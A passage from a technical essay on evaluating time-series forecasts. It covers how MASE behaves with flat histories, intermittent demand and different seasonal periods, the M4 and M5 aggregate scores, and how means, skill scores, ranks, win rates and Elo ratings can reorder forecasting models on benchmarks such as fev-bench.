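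An average of MASE values weights each series' raw errors by $1/a$, so the series with the smallest past changes can dominate it, rather than the series with the largest values, as happens with raw errors.

Taking the median over series would put P ahead again, 0.8 against 0.9. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) reports both the mean and the median MASE. However, the median does not reflect how badly a method fails on its worst series, which may matter to a user.

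A flat history makes the divisor zero, and papers and software handle this differently. *Hopformer* (2026) leaves the score undefined. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a small constant to the divisor. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) switches to the average one-step change when the seasonal divisor is below a trillionth, and to 1 if that average is also zero. The forecasting library Darts used to stop with an error. Its *Release Notes* describe a newer default that gives a missing value if the forecast was wrong and a score of 1.0 if it was right.

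The rules give different results even in a simple case, where a series has a constant past and one method misses by 2 while another is exactly right. The constant in the second row is an example value.

| Rule for a zero divisor | Score for a miss of 2 | Score for a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leave undefined (*Hopformer*) | none | none |
| Add a constant, here 0.001 (*Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*) | 2,000 | 0 |
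| Fall back to 1 (*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*) | 2 | 0 |
| Default in Darts | missing | 1.0 |

Falling back to a divisor of 1 turns the score into a raw error in the series' own units. It also doesn't help with P and Q, because their divisor of 0.01 is far above the threshold of one trillionth. By default, Darts gives a perfect forecast of a flat series the same score as a forecast of an ordinary series whose error matches the baseline's error on past data.

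Some benchmarks set the difficult series aside. BOOM is a benchmark of observability data, the measurements engineers collect to monitor software systems, and many of its series contain long constant stretches. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduced BOOM, puts every series on which the seasonal naive has zero error, either in the past or in the test period, into a separate subset. The foundation models all had extremely low MASE on that subset. Shchur and colleagues checked the tasks in fev-bench and found no series whose divisor was near zero.

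A divisor calculated from a short history can be unreliable even when it isn't small. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series. With 24 monthly values, the divisor is an average of only 12 seasonal changes. In one scenario, its standard deviation across repeated simulations was 33 percent of its mean, compared with 9 percent with 200 values. In another scenario, the figure was between 34 and 44 percent at every length, so a long history doesn't always help. The study therefore bases its conclusions on ratios between the methods' errors on the same series, because the shared divisor cancels.

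### Series with many zeros

Flat histories are common in intermittent demand, where most periods have no sales. Prestwich and colleagues give the example of aircraft spare parts such as wings and jet engines. Suppose a part sold one unit on each of two separate days in 1,000. Each sale causes two changes of 1, one up and one down, so the average absolute day-to-day change is 4/999, or 0.004. If the part then sells one unit in a 28-day test window, a forecast of zero has an MAE of 0.036 and a MASE of 8.9. If it sells nothing, the same forecast has a MASE of 0. A single sale in those four weeks therefore moves the series from one of the easiest in the collection to one of the hardest.

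The other measures do worse. MAPE is undefined on every day without sales, and sMAPE is 200 on those days for any forecast other than zero. Step-by-step ratios to a naive baseline's errors are useless because those errors are so often zero. Hyndman and Koehler's examples included monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which were zero in some months, and monthly returns on Disney stock, which include zeros and negative values. MASE was the only measure they tested that worked on all of their examples. It fails entirely only when all past values are the same, though P and Q show that it becomes unhelpful before that.

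### The seasonal period

MASE also depends on the seasonal period $m$. For the quarterly series, $m=4$ gives a divisor of 2. With $m=1$, the divisor is the average change from one quarter to the next, which is 9.4, and the method's MASE falls from 1.5 to 0.32 for the same forecasts.

Analysts normally set $m$ from the sampling frequency. They agree on 12 for monthly data and mostly use 24 for hourly data, though *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses 168, which compares each hour with the same hour a week earlier. They differ on other frequencies. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, uses 7 for daily data. In August 2020, GluonTS, an open-source library many researchers use for scoring, defaulted to 1 for daily and weekly data. A user proposed 7 and 52 instead in *Change seasonality of "D" to 7,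 and 52 for "W"*. The 2020 study of weekly series uses 52 when a series covers at least a full year and 1 otherwise, but it keeps 1 for the M4 data so that its figures match the competition's.

The choice can reverse a ranking when series have different seasonal patterns. Suppose a dataset has two daily series, a museum's visitor numbers and a price. The visitor numbers have a strong weekly pattern, so they change on average by 10 from one day to the next and by 4 from one week to the next. The price drifts, so it changes on average by 4 in a day and by 10 in a week.

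| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, museum visitors | 4 | 6 |
| MAE, price | 6 | 4 |
| Mean MASE with $m=1$ | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mean MASE with $m=7$ | 0.80 | 0.95 |

B wins with a period of 1, because the museum has the larger divisor and the price counts for more, but A wins with a period of 7.

A software update can make this switch without anyone noticing. Programs often look up the period from a short label for the sampling frequency, such as "H" for hourly. If an update to another library changes the label to "h", a lookup that includes only "H" has no match, and a program that then falls back to 1 scores hourly data against one-hour changes instead of one-day changes. The GluonTS release notes, reproduced by Safety, a site that tracks software packages, list an extension of the lookup to minute data. Notes for a later version list a fix for missing values in the seasonal error,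 the divisor in MASE.

In 2024 the user nate-gillman, a doctoral student, asked in *How to evaluate the models' performance through metrics such as MASE?* which seasonal period would reproduce the results for Chronos, Amazon's foundation model. The student had seen researchers estimate the period for each dataset, set it to 168 for hourly taxi counts, or use 1. The developers replied with a GluonTS script and told users to install version 2.1 of pandas, which supplies the frequency labels. Another user ran the script on M4's hourly data and got a MASE of 0.74, while the paper reported 0.88. A developer thought the likely cause was a recent correction to the forecasting code, so the period is not the only thing that can change a published score. The safest practice is to state the period. Aksu and colleagues' evaluation code for GIFT-Eval makes it an explicit argument of the scoring function.

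### What counts as a good forecast

When the future is uncertain, the best forecast depends on the error measure. The median minimises the expected absolute error. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the error for every outcome above it and increases the error by the same amount for every outcome below it, so raising it helps until half the probability lies on each side. The mean minimises the expected value of the squared error $(y-f)^2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $f$ is the forecast. For the shop whose sales are equally likely to be 2, 3, 5, 6 or 14, the best forecast is the median, 5, under absolute error and the mean, 6, under squared error.

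| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected MAE | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **44%** | 3.4 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 60% | **3.0** | 4.36 |
| 6 | 75% | 3.2 | **4.24** |

Three forecasters who know the shop's sales pattern perfectly could each come first under a different measure. Dividing a series' errors by a constant doesn't change which forecast scores best, so for any one series MASE favours forecasts of the median and RMSSE favours forecasts of the mean.

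The difference is greatest on intermittent series. If a product sells one unit on 20 percent of days and none on the rest, its median daily sales are 0 and its mean is 0.2. Always forecasting 0 gives an MAE of 0.20, and always forecasting 0.2 gives an MAE of 0.32. But the mean forecast has the lower mean squared error, at 0.16 compared with 0.20 for the zero forecast.

Prestwich and colleagues simulated 100,000 periods of such demand and compared three methods. The first always forecast zero. The second, simple exponential smoothing, forecast a weighted average of past demand, with more weight on recent periods. The third, a variant of Croston's method, smoothed order sizes and the gaps between orders separately. With sales in 20 percent of periods, nearly always of one unit, the results were close to those calculated above.

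| | Always zero | Exponential smoothing | Croston variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.201 | 0.321 | 0.318 |
| Mean squared error | 0.202 | 0.169 | 0.163 |

The zero forecast came first under MAE in three of the study's four basic settings, and in the fourth the three methods were almost tied. Under squared error, Croston's method came first and the zero forecast last in all four. When sales came in streaks, squared error ranked smoothing ahead of Croston's method. The study counts this as another failure because it assumes from the start that Croston's method is better. That verdict is debatable, since recent demand is informative during a streak and smoothing reacts to it faster.

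The same effect can hide differences between foundation models. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) tested models with 20 million to 709 million parameters on daily series in which about 73 percent of days were dry. The models' median forecast was zero for most days. On at least 97 percent of test windows, each larger model had exactly the same MASE as the smallest. The model with 46 million parameters scored 0.6398, the same as a forecast of zero for every day. Scores for the whole forecast distribution did differ between models.

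A median forecast of zero is of little use for stock planning. Suppose each of 100 spare parts has a 40 percent chance of selling 10 units on a given day. The median for each part is 0, so the medians add up to 0, but the warehouse will ship about 400 units. The mean for each part is 4, and the means add up to 400. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend squared errors for intermittent series, but prefer absolute errors where outliers are a nuisance rather than something to predict.

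A comparison can also be unfair because the methods were trained to minimise different errors. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which every method is scored by MAE but only the proposed method is trained to minimise absolute error, while the competitors minimise squared error. The competitors therefore forecast the mean and score worse on MAE, which favours the median. A method that forecasts a whole distribution can avoid this by using its median for absolute error and its mean for squared error. GIFT-Eval's results files have separate columns for the squared error of the mean and of the median.

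### How the M4 and M5 competitions combined scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler advised against every measure used in the first and third M-competitions. The organisers of the fourth, M4, adopted MASE but kept sMAPE beside it. They combined the two in the overall weighted average (OWA):

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{b}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{b}}\right).$$

The subscript $b$ marks the scores of a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (2020) notes that this baseline has an OWA of exactly 1.0. If its sMAPE is 13.5 and its MASE is 1.9, a method with a sMAPE of 12.0 and a MASE of 1.6 has ratios of 0.889 and 0.842, which average to an OWA of 0.865.

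The organisers averaged each measure over the series before dividing by the baseline's average. This avoids unstable ratios for individual series, but a flat history can still distort the MASE half. In the example of P and Q, the means of 2.79 and 2.39 would enter the formula unchanged. The baseline also affects the relative weight of the two halves, because differences in sMAPE count for less when the baseline does badly on sMAPE. The two measures are minimised by different forecasts, so it is unclear what an entrant should aim for. Shchur and colleagues, citing Kolassa, advise against combining conflicting measures within a task for this reason.

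The M5 competition of 2020 used a single measure. Its data were retail sales, many of them intermittent, and its organisers chose RMSSE with a one-step divisor, which favours the mean. They also wanted products with more revenue to count for more. As Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, the 30,490 individual sales series were added up in various ways to form a hierarchy of 12 levels, with the total of all sales at the top and 42,840 series altogether. The weighted RMSSE (WRMSSE) is

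$$\text{WRMSSE}=\sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840}w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{\text{sales of series } i}{\text{total sales}},$$

with sales in dollars over the last 28 days of the training period. Each level has a twelfth of the weight, so the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 series at the bottom together.

Revenue weights reduce the damage from flat histories when the flat series sell little. Suppose the last series in the example of P and Q accounts for 0.01 percent of sales and the other 99 share the rest. The weighted scores are 0.82 for P and 0.91 for Q, so P keeps its lead. But a product that sold steadily and then changed abruptly can still have both a large score and a large weight.

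WRMSSE does not measure money lost, because the same dollar error can count more for one product than for another. Suppose rice and ice cream have the same price and revenue, so their weights are equal. Past daily sales changed by about 5 units for rice and 50 for ice cream. A daily miss of 20 units has an RMSSE of 4 for rice and 0.4 for ice cream, so the same dollar error counts ten times as much for rice. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, who found that M5's ranking was unstable when they split the data in half, consider absolute error in dollars a reasonable alternative. Dollars are easy to interpret, and the error doesn't have to be scaled by past sales changes.

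## Ways of combining scaled errors: means, ranks and win rates

After scaling, each method has one unit-free error per task, such as an average MASE or an error ratio. In a benchmark with 100 tasks, the organisers still have to combine each method's 100 errors into one number.

### The arithmetic mean depends on the baseline

The arithmetic mean of the error ratios, the obvious choice, can favor whichever method serves as the baseline. Suppose method X has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and method Y has errors of 2 and 1. With Y as the baseline, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so X looks 25 percent worse than Y. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so Y looks 25 percent worse than X.

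An unrelated baseline can also decide which model has the lower average. Suppose X has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and Y has errors of 2 and 1. If the baseline's errors are 1 and 4, X's scaled errors average 0.75 and Y's average 1.125. If the baseline's errors are 4 and 1, those averages swap. Dividing by the baseline's error gives more weight to tasks on which the baseline did well, whereas an average of raw errors gives more weight to tasks with large errors.

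The geometric mean avoids this. It multiplies the $R$ ratios and takes the $R$-th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. For X and Y it gives √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both directions. Comparing any two methods under it shows why:

$$\frac{\left(\prod_r E^X_r/B_r\right)^{1/R}}{\left(\prod_r E^Y_r/B_r\right)^{1/R}}=\left(\prod_r \frac{E^X_r}{E^Y_r}\right)^{1/R}.$$

When two methods are compared by the geometric mean of their relative errors, the baseline's errors cancel, so the choice of baseline doesn't change the order of the methods or the relative gap between them. Fleming and Wallace made this case for computer benchmarks in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), warning that arithmetic means of normalised results lead to mistaken conclusions.

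In the four-dataset example, method A had error ratios of 0.70, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.10, and method B had 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80.

| | Seasonal naive | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean of raw errors, load in megawatts | 10.0 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Geometric mean of raw errors, load in gigawatts | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.35 |

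B comes first in every row. The last two rows use raw errors in mixed units, but the order of the methods and the relative gaps between them are the same. Switching to gigawatts divides every method's product by 1,000, so the comparison doesn't change. A geometric mean over tasks therefore doesn't need scaled errors, and the baseline mainly makes the result easier to read. Scaling still matters within a task, where the errors of many series go into one arithmetic mean.

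A geometric mean, however, doesn't correspond to any total. A method with ratios of 0.1 and 1.9 has an arithmetic mean of 1.0 and a geometric mean of 0.44. If the baseline's errors cost the same amount of money on both tasks, and cost is proportional to error, the method saves nothing, even though its geometric mean implies that it cuts the error by more than half.

### Human adjustments to sales forecasts

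In one study, the choice of mean determined whether experts' changes to a company's forecasts appeared to improve them. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) examined a European maker of household and personal care products. Each month, software forecast the next month's demand for the company's 412 products, and its experts could then change the forecasts. They changed 69 percent of them, and 71 percent of those changes were upward.

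The usual measures gave conflicting results on the forecasts that the experts changed. MAPE rose from 47.9 to 56.9 percent, which suggests that the changes made the forecasts worse, but the median percentage error fell from 25.0 to 20.0 percent, which suggests that they helped. MAPE was unreliable here because upward adjustments did the most damage when demand turned out to be low, which is when MAPE exaggerates errors.

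Davydenko and Fildes argue that MASE has a bias of its own, in favour of the benchmark. They show that it is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios, where each series contributes the method's MAE divided by the benchmark's, weighted by the number of forecasts. Halving the benchmark's error on a series lowers that series' ratio by 0.5, while doubling the error raises it by 1, so a method that does each once looks worse than the benchmark, as X and Y did. (This holds exactly only if the divisor is the benchmark's error on the same forecasts, not on past data as in the usual MASE.)

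Their alternative is a weighted geometric mean of relative MAEs:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{\text{MAE of the adjusted forecasts for series } i}{\text{MAE of the software's forecasts for series } i}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of series and $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$, so a product with 30 months of forecasts counts ten times as much as one with three. The software's forecast is the benchmark, and a value below 1 means the experts improved on it.

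An earlier working paper, *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010), isolates the effect of the choice of mean. It divides errors by the software's MAE on the same company's data and averages the ratios both ways. The last column below comes from the 2013 paper.

| Adjustments | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Share that improved the forecast |
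|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 1.12 | 0.96 | 53.5% |
| Downward | 0.86 | 0.71 | 66.1% |
| All | 1.02 | 0.90 | 57.1% |

The experts' changes made the forecasts 2 percent worse by the arithmetic mean and 10 percent better by the geometric mean. Downward changes helped a good deal by both measures, so the difference comes mostly from the upward ones. The 2013 paper also computes MASE with the naive forecast's past errors as the divisor. The adjusted forecasts then score 0.90 and the software's forecasts 0.96, so with this divisor the experts improved the forecasts even by the arithmetic mean.

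The geometric result is more believable, since the share of successful adjustments is consistent with it and trimming the most extreme 5 percent of series at each end changes it only from 0.90 to 0.89. But a 10 percent improvement on this measure doesn't mean a 10 percent cut in the cost of holding stock. The measure gives a slow seller the same weight as a best seller with the same number of forecasts, and Davydenko and Fildes describe the link between accuracy and supply-chain performance as indirect.

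They also warn about short series. If every series has a single forecast, the measure becomes a geometric mean of individual error ratios, which favours methods with many tiny errors and a few huge ones. They simulated two methods whose errors had the same variance, one with heavy-tailed errors and one with normal errors. The geometric mean of the ratios was 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed method. When they reduced the normal method's variance so that the heavy-tailed method had a 10 percent higher RMSE, the ratio was still 0.76 in favour of the heavy-tailed method.

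The geometric mean can favor a method whose errors vary more. A method that misses by 0.5 half the time and by 1.5 the other half has the same average error as one that always misses by 1, but the geometric mean of its errors is √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.87, so it appears 13 percent better. Averaging the errors of several forecasts before taking the ratio reduces this bias, which was negligible in Davydenko and Fildes's experiments once a series had more than four forecasts.

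### Ratios close to zero

A geometric mean over tasks has the same weakness as one over single forecasts, since one perfect result makes it 0. If the baseline has zero error on a task, the ratio for that task is undefined.

In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues limit the ratios before averaging them. Their skill score is

$$S=1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_r}{B_r};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right),$$

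where clip replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, so a skill score of 0.40 means that the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.60. Suppose a method matches the baseline on 99 tasks and has a ratio of one millionth on the last. Without the limits its skill score would be 13 percent, and with them it is 4.5 percent. Clipping has a small cost, because the order of methods is certain to be the same for every baseline only if no ratio reaches a limit.

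Clipping doesn't help with ratios that are small but not extreme enough to be clipped. If one method has a ratio of 0.02 on an easy task and another has 0.04, both are nearly perfect, but the difference affects the geometric mean as much as the difference between 0.5 and 1. On a benchmark with 97 tasks, that alone makes the first method's geometric mean 0.7 percent lower. Gaps between neighbouring models near the top of GIFT-Eval can be smaller than that.

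BOOM's observability data contains many zeros. Its developers divide each error by the seasonal naive forecast's error and average the ratios with what *This Time is Different* calls a shifted geometric mean, which adds a small constant to every ratio, takes the geometric mean and subtracts the constant. Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier from the Past*, give the constant as 0.00001 and count 7,413 tasks. BOOM's developers exclude 663 of these, or 9 percent, from the main ranking because the seasonal naive forecast has zero error on them, leaving 6,750.

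With so many tasks, one perfect forecast, with a ratio of 0, lowers the geometric mean by only about 0.2 percent. In a benchmark of 100 tasks with the same constant, it would lower the mean by 11 percent. The constant also doesn't limit the effect of very large ratios. Choudhry and colleagues tested a method that improves foundation models' forecasts by averaging forecasts from altered versions of the same history. For Amazon's Chronos-2, it reduced MASE on BOOM by 4.4 percent overall, but its worst result on a single task was 199 percent worse than without the method. On GIFT-Eval, its worst result was 8 percent worse. They attribute the worst BOOM results to a few nearly constant series.

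### Baselines and the size of a skill score

The choice of baseline changes the size of skill scores but not their order. In fev-bench's results for forecast distributions, Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3 percent against the seasonal naive. The plain naive forecast scores −45.4 percent, so its errors are 1.454 times the seasonal naive's. If the plain naive were the baseline, Chronos-2's ratio would be 0.527/1.454 = 0.36 and its skill score about 64 percent, provided that no ratio reaches the limits. TiRex, the next model, would go from 42.6 to about 61 percent.

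Skill scores from benchmarks with different baselines are not comparable. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes such as new settings in a data centre or power grid. Its baseline repeats the last value, and its best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, has a skill score of 72.5 percent. That score can't be compared with fev-bench's 47.3 percent. A negative score means the method did worse than the baseline. Linear regression, for example, scored 49 percent when the future event repeated a past one and −7 percent when it went beyond anything in the history.

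### Ranks, win rates and Elo scores

Another approach uses only the order of the errors, not their size. A method's mean rank is the average of its ranks across all tasks, where rank 1 is the smallest error. Its win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods, over all tasks, that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

These two always agree. With $M$ methods, the one in place $p$ on a task beats $M-p$ of the $M-1$ others, so its share of wins there is $1-(p-1)/(M-1)$. Averaging over tasks gives

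$$\text{win rate}=1-\frac{\text{mean rank}-1}{M-1}.$$

A lower mean rank always means a higher win rate. Among the 21 methods in fev-bench, Chronos-2's win rate of 91.4 percent corresponds to a mean rank of 2.7, and the seasonal naive's win rate of 19.6 percent corresponds to a mean rank of 17.1. Shchur and colleagues prefer win rates because they lie between 0 and 1 however many methods are compared, and because the same calculation works for just two methods.

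Bradley–Terry scores, better known as Elo ratings from chess, look quite different. The model gives each method $j$ a strength $\theta_j$ and assumes that it beats method $k$ with probability

$$P(j \text{ beats } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\theta_j-\theta_k)}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program then finds the strengths that best explain the recorded wins.

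Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo scores also rank methods in the same order as win rates, as long as every method has a result on every task. When the Elo model is fitted as well as possible, each method's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If method $j$ has a higher strength than method $k$, the model predicts that $j$ does better than $k$ against every third method, and that $j$ wins more than half of the comparisons between $j$ and $k$. So $j$'s predicted total is higher, and so is its actual total. The argument fails when results are missing, because methods no longer face the same opponents on the same tasks.

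Ranks need no baseline, count a zero error as a win, and prevent any single task from dominating. But methods are ranked on their average error within each task, so ranking can't undo the effects of that averaging. In the earlier example, P was better on 99 series and Q on one nearly flat series, yet Q had the lower mean MASE and so would win that task.

The second limit is that a win by 0.1 percent counts as much as a win by 50 percent, so a larger reduction in error can come with fewer wins. On GIFT-Eval, Choudhry and colleagues' method reduced the MASE of Chronos-2 by 0.97 percent, with 55 wins and 38 losses against the unmodified model. It reduced the MASE of PatchTST-FM-R1, an IBM model, by only 0.49 percent, but with 64 wins and 28 losses.

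### How other methods change the order

Mean rank is pool-dependent, meaning that the order of two methods can depend on which other methods are included. In the four-dataset example, A beats B on electricity and B beats A on the other three datasets, so B has the better mean rank, 1.25 against 1.75. If three more methods are added that all fall between A and B on electricity and do worse than A on the other datasets, B's mean rank rises to 2 while A's stays at 1.75, which puts A ahead.

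| Dataset | A's place among two | B's place among two | A's place among five | B's place among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Temperature | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unemployment rate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

A now ranks ahead of B, although neither method's forecasts have changed. With the new methods included, B loses to A by four places on one dataset and still beats it by one place on each of the other three. A's win rate rises from 25 to 81 percent, while B's stays at 75 percent. The geometric means are still 0.98 and 0.76, because each depends only on the method's own errors and the baseline's.

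Including variants of a method in a comparison can improve its mean rank relative to a rival's, even without any bad intent. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe a researcher who compares a new algorithm, several weaker variants of it and an existing rival. On datasets where the new algorithm wins, its variants often beat the rival too, and the rival drops to last place. On datasets where the rival wins, the new algorithm comes second, just ahead of its variants. Publishing a family of models in several sizes produces the same pattern.

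Their main concern is a common significance test in which two algorithms count as significantly different when their mean ranks are far enough apart. With $m$ algorithms and $n$ datasets, the test divides the gap in mean ranks by $\sqrt{m(m+1)/(6n)}$. In one of their examples, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a test on those two alone finds no difference. With three other algorithms in the table, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, just above the threshold of 1.4, so the difference counts as significant.

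The mean-rank test can also miss a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 datasets on which B was clearly better than A, and added three algorithms far better than both. The extra algorithms didn't change the gap between A and B, but they raised the threshold for significance by a factor of √5. A test that counts wins between A and B detected the difference 94 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the mean-rank test.

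Benavoli and colleagues found the same instability in real results for seven classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on 54 datasets. The difference between naive Bayes, a standard method, and an extension of it was significant in seven of the ten possible groups of four algorithms that include both. They recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes some account of the size of the differences. For this pair, that test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other algorithms are in the group.

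A direct comparison of two methods doesn't depend on the rest of the pool, but pairwise comparisons don't always produce a ranking. Suppose that, from best to worst, the methods rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no ranking agrees with all three results. A single ranking therefore requires something beyond pairwise wins, and averaging each method's wins over all its opponents makes the result depend on the pool again.

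In practice, one extra model often has little effect. Shchur and colleagues publish fev-bench results with and without Salesforce's Moirai-2.0. Leaving it out raises the win rate of IBM's FlowState from 73.3 to 74.2 percent and that of Amazon's older Chronos-Bolt from 67.0 to 68.1 percent. No model changes place, and no skill score changes. Rankings have reversed, though, on leaderboards that have accepted many new models.

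### fev-bench by win rate and by skill score

Shchur and colleagues publish both the win rate and the skill score because the win rate ignores the size of the differences and depends on which methods are compared, while the skill score may not show how often a method wins. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from 96 datasets in seven domains, and 46 of the tasks come with covariates, extra series such as prices or weather that may help predict the target. The results below are for forecast distributions, scored with the scaled quantile loss.

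| Model | Win rate | Place | Skill score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 1 | 47.3% | 1 |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 2 | 42.6% | 2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 3 | 42.2% | 3 |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 4 | 39.9% | 6 |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 5 | 40.8% | 5 |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 6 | 41.5% | 4 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.4% | 7 | 39.3% | 7 |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 12 | 20.7% | 16 |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | 16 | −26.8% | 19 |
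| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 19 | 0.0% | 18 |

The top three models are the same by win rate and by geometric mean, but FlowState, Toto and TabPFN-TS appear in reverse order. FlowState has a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS, while TabPFN-TS has a 2.7 percent lower geometric mean error. The same reversal occurs under MASE, where TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 also swap second and third place.

Covariates probably explain much of this. TabPFN-TS can use covariates whose future values are known, such as holidays or planned promotions, and FlowState can't use any. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, Shchur and colleagues found that TabPFN-TS had a skill score of 42.5 percent with the covariates and 34.1 percent without them. A model that wins by a wide margin on such tasks and loses narrowly on many others will have a high skill score and a modest win rate. A retailer with promotion plans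 would have good reason to prefer TabPFN-TS, but someone forecasting series without covariates would not.

AutoETS, a classical method that picks a smoothing model automatically, shows the opposite pattern. It beats other methods more often than the seasonal naive does, but its skill score is 27 percent worse than the seasonal naive's. Its single-number forecasts are slightly better than the baseline's, with a skill score of 2.3 percent under MASE, so the poor overall score probably comes from a few very poor forecast distributions. Five tasks at the upper limit of 100 would raise a method's geometric mean by 26 percent. Whether AutoETS should rank lower because of such failures depends on whether the user would notice them and discard the forecasts.

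Shchur and colleagues tested how much the pairwise results depended on the choice of tasks. They drew 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100 and recomputed the results, repeating this 1,000 times. Chronos-2 clearly kept its lead over every other model, but the test did not show a clear difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

Shchur and colleagues also tried other weights. Giving each sampling frequency the same total weight moves TabPFN-TS ahead of Toto by win rate, and FlowState ahead of Toto by skill score. Giving each of the seven domains the same weight puts Toto ahead of TabPFN-TS by skill score, 39.9 to 39.7 percent. They describe the rankings as nearly identical under all three weightings, which is fair for the table as a whole, but the order of these three models depends on the weights and on whether they are ranked by win rate or skill score.

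### The case for the mean score

A paper from June 2026 objects to ranks and win rates on different grounds. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, argue that they can favour a wrong model even with an unlimited number of series. (Corani also worked on the 2015 paper about rank tests.)

Scores such as the quantile loss and CRPS are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true distribution has the best expected score, although a wrong forecast can score better in any particular test. The arithmetic mean estimates this expected score. The mean rank of two models depends only on which one wins more often, so it favours model A whenever the median of the score differences favours A. If the differences are skewed, their mean and median can have opposite signs, and the mean rank then favours the model with the worse mean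 score.

The quantile loss for a high quantile is very skewed, because a forecast that is too low is rare but gets a far larger loss than one that is too high. Corani and colleagues scored the correct forecast on 100,000 draws from a standard normal distribution and measured the skewness of the losses, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution. Skewness above 1 is commonly considered strong, and above 5 extreme. The skewness was 1.9 for CRPS, 4.1 for the 90th percentile and 18.3 for the 99th.

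They then simulated 100,000 series from the same distribution and compared two models. One forecast the true distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other forecast a distribution that was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. At the 99th percentile, the true model forecasts 2.33 and the narrow one 1.98. When the outcome is below both forecasts, the narrow model's loss is lower by 0.007. When it is above both, the narrow model's loss is higher by 0.69. The narrow model therefore has a slightly lower loss on most series and a much higher loss on a few.

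With four test values per series, there is a 91 percent chance that all four are below 1.98, in which case the narrow model wins the series. Its mean rank was 1.09, compared with 1.91 for the true model. Adding more series doesn't help, because the narrow model would win about 91 percent of those too, but longer tests do, since each one is more likely to include an outcome that the narrow model misses badly.

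Corani and colleagues tried four ways of combining the series. The arithmetic mean selected the true model in every case. The table lists the other methods that selected the narrow model.

| Test values per series | CRPS | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Geometric mean of ratios | Mean rank, median, geometric mean of ratios | Mean rank, median, geometric mean of ratios |
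| 28 | None | None | Mean rank, median |
| 100 | None | None | None |

With the true model as the baseline, the geometric mean ranked the models wrongly on all three measures with four test values and correctly on all three with 28. Corani and colleagues conclude that geometric means of ratios, and therefore skill scores, are reliable only when the tests are long enough for each score to be close to its expected value. This fits Davydenko and Fildes's warning, since the geometric mean unduly favors methods with more uneven errors when there are few forecasts. The wrong rankings in the simulation had small margins, though. For example, under CRPS with four values, the geometric mean put the narrow model ahead by half a percent.

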